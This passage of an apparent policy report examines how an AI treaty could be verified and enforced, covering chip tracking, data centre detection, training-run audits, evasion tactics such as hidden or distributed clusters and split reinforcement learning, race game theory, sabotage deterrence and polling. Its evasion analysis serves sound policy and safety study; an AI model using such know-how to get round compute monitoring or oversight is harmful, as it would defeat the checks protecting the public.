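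The bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), but these are much easier to cheat. In March, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could comply. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia announced on 30 November that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its own location tool, which covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Those chips are well under 1% of the world total.

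A location check also doesn't reveal who is using a chip. In his opening statement to the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). All of those chips could pass a location check. A treaty body would need to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were.

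### Finding and inspecting data centres

States would register their large data centres, and inspectors would look for unregistered ones. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested an automated system for recognising data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, but caution that this figure rests on one study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

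These results assume that nobody is trying to hide a cluster. A government could put one underground or beside a factory whose power use would disguise it. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW, and aluminium smelters also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But concealment creates other risks for the cheat. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre. A government might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building them, and somebody there could reveal the project.

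At a registered site, inspectors would count chips and look for unexplained space or equipment. The IAEA visits nuclear plants during construction to check that they match the declared design, and treaty inspectors could do the same to look for hidden server rooms. They could also install cameras in housings that would reveal tampering. Cameras would help with a site like Megaspeed's, because a single visit would show only that the chips were there that day.

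Remote video inspections would be cheaper than visits in person. The site's staff would walk through it on a live call and show the building, racks, serial numbers and system dashboards. Because staff could deceive inspectors by showing a different room or altered screens, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using video calls to follow up an earlier visit in person. An owner could also delay inspectors while moving equipment, so a treaty should set short deadlines for access and treat refusal itself as a breach.

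### Checking what a cluster computes

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether their owner is using them for a forbidden training run. Shavit's proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. Each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
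3. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer must match every snapshot to a declared run.
4. Trusted computers repeat short stretches of the run to see whether they produce nearly the same weights.

Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 1,000 chips, which is expensive but feasible. Detecting a false transcript is harder. A developer could design the data or code so that the repeated stretches give the right result even though the training described in the transcript never happened. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes among the unsolved problems.

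A developer could also leave a run out of its declarations. Inspectors could look for the missing work by adding up the time that the declared jobs should have taken and comparing the total with the chips' power use. Suppose 10,000 chips ran at full power for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days, but the declared jobs needed only 240,000. The other 60,000 chip-days could have been used for a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice MIRI's cap.

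Power meters can't measure computation exactly, and small errors matter at a large site. If 100,000 chips run all year and inspectors can account for their work only to within 5%, about 1.8 million chip-days could go undetected. That is enough for 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 60 times MIRI's cap. An operator could therefore hide far more forbidden work in a large declared data centre than in a secret cluster of 1,000 chips. Power metering would suit a treaty with a high cap much better than one with MIRI's cap.

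Inspectors can also monitor network traffic. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, and a device called a network tap could copy a random sample of the traffic between servers. Analysts would check whether the sample matched the declared work. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware close to the chips, and analysts couldn't read encrypted traffic without the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler location, the link between a data centre and the outside world. A monitor there could record everything that enters or leaves, but it wouldn't help inspectors find an undeclared data centre.

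Software can already recognise AI training from simple signs such as power and network use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified it with 95% accuracy for ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an owner who disguises training as something else. Even if every owner were honest, a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of 10,000 permitted jobs would give inspectors 500 false alarms to investigate.

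### Devices built into chips

A chip that recorded its own work would give inspectors much more precise information, and some of the necessary features already exist. H100s have counters for operations and memory use, although these are meant for finding faults and an owner could probably tamper with them. Many chips also have secure boot, which allows only approved basic software to run, and some have Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. In principle, a chip with both could sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model.

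Some designs would also let a chip enforce the rules. In one that Ansari describes, thousands of tiny circuits would count down an allowance of operations and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand of these circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would equal only 0.5% of the transistor count of an H100. In another design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, a separate processor would sit with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and check everything that went in or out. Inspectors could use it to enforce many different rules, but it might slow the chip down, and nobody has measured by how much.

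Ansari cites an estimate that these devices would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had them. If work began today, that would be mid-2032 at the earliest. By then, other companies may be able to make advanced chips without the devices, and older chips without them would still work.

The devices would also have to withstand attack by a government that owned the chips and could take them apart. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security device in 2020, and 55 flaws that became known in 2024 in similar Intel and AMD technologies. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

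China would have its own reasons to distrust devices from American companies. Its cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denies it. China would be more suspicious of a device that can switch a chip off, since Washington might use it in an unrelated dispute. Requiring both governments to approve any shutdown would help, as long as each could check that the chip enforced this.

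Separate devices such as power meters and network taps look more practical for the next few years. Engineers can add them to existing chips, and the two governments could design them together. The governments would still have to build and install many of these devices, perhaps millions if every chip needed its own.

### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

Evidence can also come from people, not only from chips. Training a frontier model has usually taken hundreds of people, any of whom might reveal a secret project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, leaving out others such as the people who built the data centres.

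Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others:

Chance of at least one report from 287 people = 1 − 0.99^287 = about 94%

Chance of at least one report from 20 people = 1 − 0.99^20 = about 18%

The real chances could be much lower. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and a ruthless one would also threaten their families. AI also reduces the number of people such a project needs. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden work and report it, but a government could remove that training from its own copies.

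Inspectors could make reporting easier by meeting staff regularly and in private, so that a meeting wouldn't mark anyone out as an informer. They could also interview employees about an agreed list of topics and compare the answers. Conspirators would have to keep their stories consistent, though a small, well-prepared group might manage it.

National intelligence agencies can look for breaches without the other side's consent by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and breaking into computers. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. Their evidence is harder to use in public, because sharing it may expose the source, and other countries may suspect that the agency invented the accusation. Informants are probably the most valuable complement to chip monitoring, since they could also reveal attempts to bypass the technical checks.

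### Better algorithms, newer chips and scattered sites

A hidden cluster becomes more useful over time even if its owner adds no chips. The table shows how long 1,000 hidden chips would take to match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today. It again assumes that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year and new chips are three times as fast as H100s.

| Chips and methods | Time needed |
|---|---|
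| H100s with today's methods | 7.9 years |
| H100s with three years of better algorithms | 107 days |
| New chips with three years of better algorithms | 36 days |

A site that inspectors could safely overlook today could be a serious threat in 2029. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against the rest.

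A government could also spread its chips over many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, which uses computers contributed by volunteers. In both cases, new algorithms let the machines communicate less often, so they no longer need to be in one building. An owner could keep each site below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up bank deposits.

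Splitting 10,000 chips across 625 sites would put 16 at each, which is within the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Even if slow connections halved the chips' speed, together they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days and 10^26 in 19 months. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that heat and power readings couldn't reveal sites below the limit, so inspectors would have to rely on network monitoring and in-person observation.

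But the government would still have to acquire 10,000 unregistered chips and find people to run 625 sites. A good register would make unregistered chips hard to get, and each extra site would add somebody who might reveal the project. Distributed training is therefore a bigger problem for a treaty that starts late, after millions of chips have gone to unknown owners.

### Telling running from training

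A treaty that let people keep using existing models would need a way to tell running a model from training one, since the same chips do both. Running a model usually requires much less communication between chips than training does, so inspectors could hinder training by limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. This limit would be less effective against training methods that need less communication.

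Inspectors could also check whether a model's weights change, since ordinary use leaves them fixed. An owner might evade this check by splitting reinforcement learning between two sites. A declared data centre could run the model on many problems, which looks like ordinary use, and a small hidden cluster could train on the best answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that anyone with a small secret data centre would want to use monitored clusters in ways like this, because those have most of the computing power.

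To catch this, inspectors would have to examine what the models were answering and where the answers went. That is harder with networks like those described in *Beyond Training* (2026), which split a single request among computers in different locations, some run by unvetted people.

### Protecting secrets during inspections

Developers and governments won't let foreign inspectors copy their models, but inspections could make copying possible. Inspectors need access to weights, data and code to repeat part of a training run, and the devices they install could contain hidden transmitters.

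Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters, small groups of computers that both sides help to guard. The inspectors would supply and run the machines. The country under inspection would control the room around them, block radio signals and search people on the way out. The country's data could go in, but only the result of an agreed test could come out. A thousand yes-or-no results fit into 125 bytes, while the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes, so even a dishonest inspector could smuggle out very little data.

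Confidential Computing could do the same job with less guarding if the chips were secure enough. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, running a safety test without revealing the model or the questions. However, the three were partners and had little reason to attack the chip.

Both sides could agree on one simple design for monitoring devices, publish it, and take apart a random sample to check that nobody had added anything. Governments have accepted similar intrusions before. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors visit its missiles at short notice in return for the right to inspect American ones. AI secrets are harder to protect than missiles because a thief who copies a file can use it at once.

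### Limits on research that needs little compute

The research restrictions in MIRI's draft would be the hardest part to verify. A researcher can invent a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a small model. In a year, 16 unregistered chips could complete 20 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each, and the draft would not require approval for any of those experiments.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* accepts that checks on monitored chips can't stop secret progress elsewhere. Such checks could still keep a government from using a forbidden method in its largest data centres, where the method would bring the greatest gain. Inspectors could also review training data, for example by using detection software to find text written by other models if a treaty limited its use. The two sides would first have to agree, though, on what counts as a forbidden improvement.

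The rest of the checking would depend on monitoring researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower programmes. But a small team with capable AI agents can now do work that once needed a large laboratory, so inspectors would have fewer people to interview.

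Tracking researchers would also give governments a list of people to watch, and some governments would use it for other purposes. A cautious treaty could restrict the methods used in large training runs, which inspectors have some chance of checking, and leave small experiments alone. That would let secret research continue, which is another reason for a compute cap that falls automatically.

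## What would make states join a treaty and keep to it

Even perfect inspections won't preserve a treaty if a government expects to gain more by breaking it than by complying. The terms have to make restraint the better choice, both for states deciding whether to join and for members later tempted to cheat. Economists study this with simple games in which each state's best choice depends on what the other does.

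### A two-state game

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a game with invented but convenient numbers. Two states each decide whether to race or pause. Survival is worth 1 to each state. Strategic control is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one races alone and takes it all. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. A state therefore gets:

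Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

It races alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

It pauses while the other races: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (3.2 against 2.5) or races too (1.0 against 0.6). Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, when they would have got 2.5 each if both had held back. AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma.

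The answer changes if governments believe that winning the race is dangerous. Suppose racing alone carries the same 40% risk of catastrophe as racing together. Racing alone is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, so a state whose rival pauses does better by pausing too. This holds for any risk above 34%. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because it faces the danger either way, and racing is worth 1.0 to it while pausing is worth 0.4. Neither government would be tempted to cheat on a joint pause, but each would still need to trust the other to keep to it.

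With the original numbers, they need inspections. Let p be the probability that the other state discovers a secret race in time to restart its own programme. The cheat then gets only the 1.0 of a joint race:

Expected payoff from cheating = 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 3.2 − 2.2p

Restraint pays at least as well if 3.2 − 2.2p ≤ 2.5, so p must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

A threshold of 32% sounds achievable, but it depends heavily on the stakes. If strategic control were worth 10 instead of 4, p would have to be at least 54%. Meeting the threshold also only means that cheating isn't worthwhile on average. With p at 32%, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which is a serious risk if success means superintelligence.

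Inspectors also have to discover a breach in time. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had paused. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme launched after two years would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors would then have to find breaches about twice as fast to keep the odds at 32%. By month 19, the inspections needed to keep those odds would cost more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspections would extend the agreement to about month 32, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

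These dates come from assumed numbers and a game in which even a temporary lead is decisive. In the same simulation, the original leader would still reach the most advanced level first. A more robust conclusion is that a long pause becomes harder to protect as chips accumulate, so a treaty should limit the number of new chips as well as their use.

### What models of races suggest

Much of this work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so skimping on safety helps. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster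 is worth 0 to all. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own:

Chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n

With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. In the two-team case, halving e, the enmity between the teams, reduces the risk to zero.

The model is awkward for treaties because information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, since a team with a narrow lead cuts safety to protect it. But in this model the teams choose only once and can't respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can watch each other and stop at any point. If each learns immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of danger, because a company that stops there knows its rival will follow. If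 they learn too slowly, both may race until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think their model may also apply to the United States and China.

Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can tempt each side to wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy about unreleased models makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A treaty should therefore cover unreleased models too.

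Researchers disagree about whether a sufficiently terrible risk would stop a race by itself. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that it could. They model two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win and a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. Under their formulas, a joint pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. The ratio must exceed about 8.9 for a state to pause even if its rival keeps racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead concludes that players race however large the catastrophe is, because it would also hit a state that held back and so doesn't affect the comparison between winning and losing.

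These results conflict less than they seem to. A state has good reason to hold back if it can get its rival to stop, but little reason if it expects the rival to race regardless. In the small game with a 40% risk, it is stable for both states to race and also stable for both to hold back. In that case, a treaty could do a lot of good just by changing what each government expects the other to do.

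### Chips, trade and shared benefits

Penalties reduce the amount of detection a treaty needs. If discovery costs a cheat an extra F, the threshold in the small game becomes:

p = 0.7 ÷ (2.2 + F)

A penalty of 1 lowers it from 32% to 22%. A benefit worth 1 that a state loses if caught has the same effect and also gives states outside the treaty a reason to join.

MIRI proposes penalties for countries that stay out of the treaty and benefits for those that join. Members would withhold chips from outsiders and ban imports of their AI services. The outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

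This would put strong pressure on a medium-sized country that imports its chips, but much less on the United States and China, whose membership matters most. American companies design most of the chips, and China is already subject to American export controls and is developing its own supply. The United States could offer to relax those controls, which China wants. But more chips in China would give Washington less time to respond to a secret programme there, so the offer would make sense only for chips that inspectors could monitor.

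Promises to share future wealth are less credible than benefits that start straight away, such as computing time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to study an agreement in which the winner of an AI race shares its extraordinary profits. Sharing makes losing less painful, which has the same effect in the model as lower enmity between the competitors. But a state that had won the race might stop paying. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests building AI agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. The other parties would still have to confirm that the winner was running only those agents.

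Devices built into chips could also make it less rewarding to quit a treaty, though such devices are still years away. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare agreements in which the devices only verify how chips are used with agreements in which they also enforce rules. A state that left the first kind could use all its chips freely the next day. If the devices also enforced rules, the state would first have to defeat them or make new chips, which would give the other members time to react.

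### Sanctions and force in MIRI's draft

Under Article XI of the draft treaty, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". But the United States and China each have a veto on the Council, so either could block a finding against itself. The procedure might work well against other countries, but it leaves the United States and China, which have the most computing power, to enforce the treaty against each other.

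Article XII allows a member to act alone against a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, if it has credible evidence that the actor is trying to build superintelligence or will do so imminently. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the facility. The action must be proportionate and stop once the threat is gone, and the member must publicly explain the action's purpose and targets. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to treat a legitimate action as aggression.

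Countries outside the treaty have made no such promise. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers reject strikes against more distant threats. Scher and colleagues reply that arms control agreements often leave the threat of force implicit, and that spelling it out strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty set limits. This argument is reasonable if the target is a small group with a secret data centre. But a threat against a nuclear power is hard to believe, and carrying it out could start a war.

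The rules on withdrawal have a similar weakness. A departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during its year of notice, and it remains a possible target afterwards. A government determined enough to leave would probably refuse to comply. The drafters mention a stronger option, switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. These would make leaving much less attractive, but either side might also use them in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

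### Deterrence by sabotage

Even without a treaty, states might be deterred from seeking dominance through AI because they expect rivals to sabotage their projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not advocating attacks. They also suggest ways to make this deterrence more stable, such as building data centres far from cities.

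This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to sign anything. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. In the small game, if spies have a 60% chance of finding a secret project in time and sabotage then works half the time, the chance of stopping the project is 30%, just short of the 32% needed.

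Nuclear deterrence is easier than MAIM in one important respect, because a country can wait until missiles are on their way before it responds. Under MAIM, it has to attack before its rival succeeds, based on a judgement about research it can barely observe. Work on a dangerous successor AI system can look much like ordinary use of a large data centre. An early attack would rest on weak evidence, but waiting for better evidence might give the project time to copy its model weights elsewhere. AI also tends to improve gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act.

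*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that sabotage could escalate and that new technology could make the deterrence temporary. A government might see a cyberattack on a data centre as the start of a wider war, especially if the centre also served its military.

A treaty would help with several of these problems, because inspectors would find more projects and an agreed limit on training would make it clearer when a state had gone too far. In that sense, Article XII is a form of MAIM in which states have better information. But inspections also reveal targets to an attacker. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it needs can itself threaten a state's security.

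### Lessons from earlier treaties

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1997 | 1989 |
| Result | Nine countries have nuclear weapons | Members had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023 | Countries phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls |
| Response to breaches | Inspections and sanctions, and sometimes sabotage or bombing by individual states | Loss of voting rights; air strikes by individual states | Aid tied to deadlines, with trade restrictions as a threat |
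| Withdrawal | Three months' notice; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 | 90 days' notice; nobody has left | One year's notice, after four years of obligations; nobody has left |

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them now, which is a considerable success, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason for it. The treaty's enforcement record is mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member, and inspectors uncovered most of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the UN sanctions that followed didn't make it stop. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, and both bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea's first test came more than three years after it left the treaty, but a country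 that already had a large stock of AI chips might need only months after leaving an AI treaty to build a system the treaty had banned.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how slowly members can respond to a breach. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces used sarin again in 2017, but the other members did not suspend its voting rights until 2021. The Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, yet no member is known to have demanded one. MIRI's draft adopts challenge inspections but makes them harder to use, since the Council must approve each one by consensus. The great powers also lost fairly little by giving up chemical weapons, because they had other weapons they considered more useful.

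The Montreal Protocol came closest to making it in states' interest to join and comply. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members and gave developing countries extra time and money to switch. When Russia missed its deadline in the 1990s, it received aid tied to a new schedule. When emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose after 2012, scientists measured the increase in the air and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down. But the treaty was helped by the fact that companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals and scientists could detect violations in the atmosphere. A hospital may be able to use a narrow medical model in place of a more powerful general one, but a government that wants military supremacy has no such substitute for superintelligence.

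None of the three treaties required the superpowers to give up something they considered decisive. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. They eliminated nearly 2,700 under mutual inspection. The treaty lasted three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. However, inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can compare training runs.

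### Where governments stand

In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That September, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump has changed his tone recently by talking of joint guardrails with China, but he has not accepted a limit on how capable American models may become.

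China's government is friendlier to international rules, especially ones negotiated through the UN. In July 2025 it published a global action plan for AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Neither would pause development or cap training compute. The next month it set a target of over 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. It objects to American chip controls and would have reason to distrust a freeze that preserved the American lead.

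Both governments are therefore acting as if they were in the first version of the game, where racing is to their advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is a mistake, because governments may overestimate the gains from winning and because racing makes their opponents more likely to race.

Middle powers have some influence over both. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the chip supply chain, though they aren't entirely free to use this power. ASML's most advanced machines, for example, contain light sources made in San Diego. Large markets such as the EU can make access conditional on safety standards, an approach that *Treaty-Following AI* also mentions. Smaller countries could supply neutral inspectors or start registering the data centres on their territory now. Registration would be useful even without a treaty, and would leave fewer unknown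 chips to find if the great powers later agreed on one.

### Who controls the enforcers

Enforcement on the scale of MIRI's draft treaty would give a few officials a register of the world's AI chips, files on researchers and a legal basis for attacking data centres. The United States and China could use the training limits to keep other countries permanently behind. A government could also call a political opponent's computers dangerous and seize them.

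Scher and colleagues think having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control a superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards, including multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Their comparison is a fair argument for some treaty, but it doesn't show that the enforcers need as much power as this draft gives them.

Aarne and Petrie propose more specific protections for rules built into chips. Several parties would have to approve each update, updates would expire, and a permanent set of basic rules would work like a bill of rights. A treaty could adapt these ideas by giving middle powers seats on the Council, letting researchers and companies appeal to an independent court, and making emergency powers lapse unless members renewed them. Each extra vote or appeal would make abuse harder, but it would also take up some of the few months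 in which members could still stop a breach. The treaty could therefore reserve the full process for routine decisions. In an emergency, it could let officials freeze a suspicious training run at once but require a wider vote before anyone seized or destroyed the hardware.

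## Political support, staff and time needed for each response

A treaty or law can protect people only if a government adopts it, which takes political support. The government then needs qualified staff to carry it out, and both the support and the staff have to be in place before AI development outpaces the rules.

### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and they thought so before the summer's incidents. A poll reported in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that 60% of registered voters held this view in January 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% of adults in February, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) put it at 64% in late September. The questions weren't identical, but the Hugging Face break-in and the British test that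 reached real people seem to have changed few minds.

Support for a policy depends heavily on the alternative pollsters offer. The table combines three American polls, from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a survey by the progressive firm Data for Progress, reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

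| Choice offered | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% | Same |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% | Same |
| Support or oppose a pause in advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% to 25% | Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters, September |
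| Four options for the pace of AI development | 47% slow down, 30% stop until experts can evaluate safety | Quinnipiac, US adults, released 30 September |

In these polls, support for a ban ranges from a fifth of voters to two-thirds, depending on the alternatives offered. A ban or pause wins easily when the only alternative is to carry on as before, but support for stopping falls to between 21% and 30% when people can choose standards or a slower pace instead. The public's first choice therefore appears to be compulsory standards and slower development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

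The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, and the wording of its poll probably raised support for it. The description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The poll also used an opt-in online panel, which is less reliable than a random sample. But support for federal oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight versions of the question, and it differed little by party. Among Democrats, 64% supported a formal review before release, as did 66% of Republicans.

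Americans are less sure about slowing down when it could help China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in a September poll for Politico, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to risk falling behind to prevent it. Trump's voters preferred a pause to continued development by 44% to 40%, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found majority support for stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead. The wording may explain much of the difference, since "stricter rules" sounds milder than slowing down.

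### Opinion on international control

Pollsters have asked far less about a treaty. The nearest question in the AI Policy Institute's survey was about coordinating standards with allies, which 55% supported and 26% opposed, one of the weakest results in the survey. The question also doesn't cover an agreement with China, which isn't an ally.

A RAND survey suggests some public support for international control of AI. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who did choose a form of control picked a multinational or a public–private partnership over the US government or private firms alone.

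On a ten-point scale, 72% of these respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher. Sargent and colleagues estimated how each attitude affected the choice of institution, holding the others and some personal characteristics constant. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23% for each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring AI, and by about 18% for each extra point they gave to American leadership. So people can want America to lead and still trust an international body. But respondents weren't asked whether they would accept Chinese inspectors or a cap on American models, and a treaty's success would probably depend on those terms.

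Opinion outside the United States is mixed. In the Politico poll, which questioned over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries, support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. The alternative was to continue for "significant benefits" (Digi24, *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*). But a Gallup survey found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). A government that sees AI mainly as a chance to get richer won't easily sign a treaty to freeze it.

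### The midterms and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

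That question combined two issues. In March, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). A voter angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion on safety frameworks. The Democrats also had little advantage on AI in September, when 23% of adults trusted them more on the subject, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

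The new majorities can pass an AI bill through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, they would need four Republicans. Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone votes. A treaty also needs two-thirds of the Senate, and the president has to submit it first.

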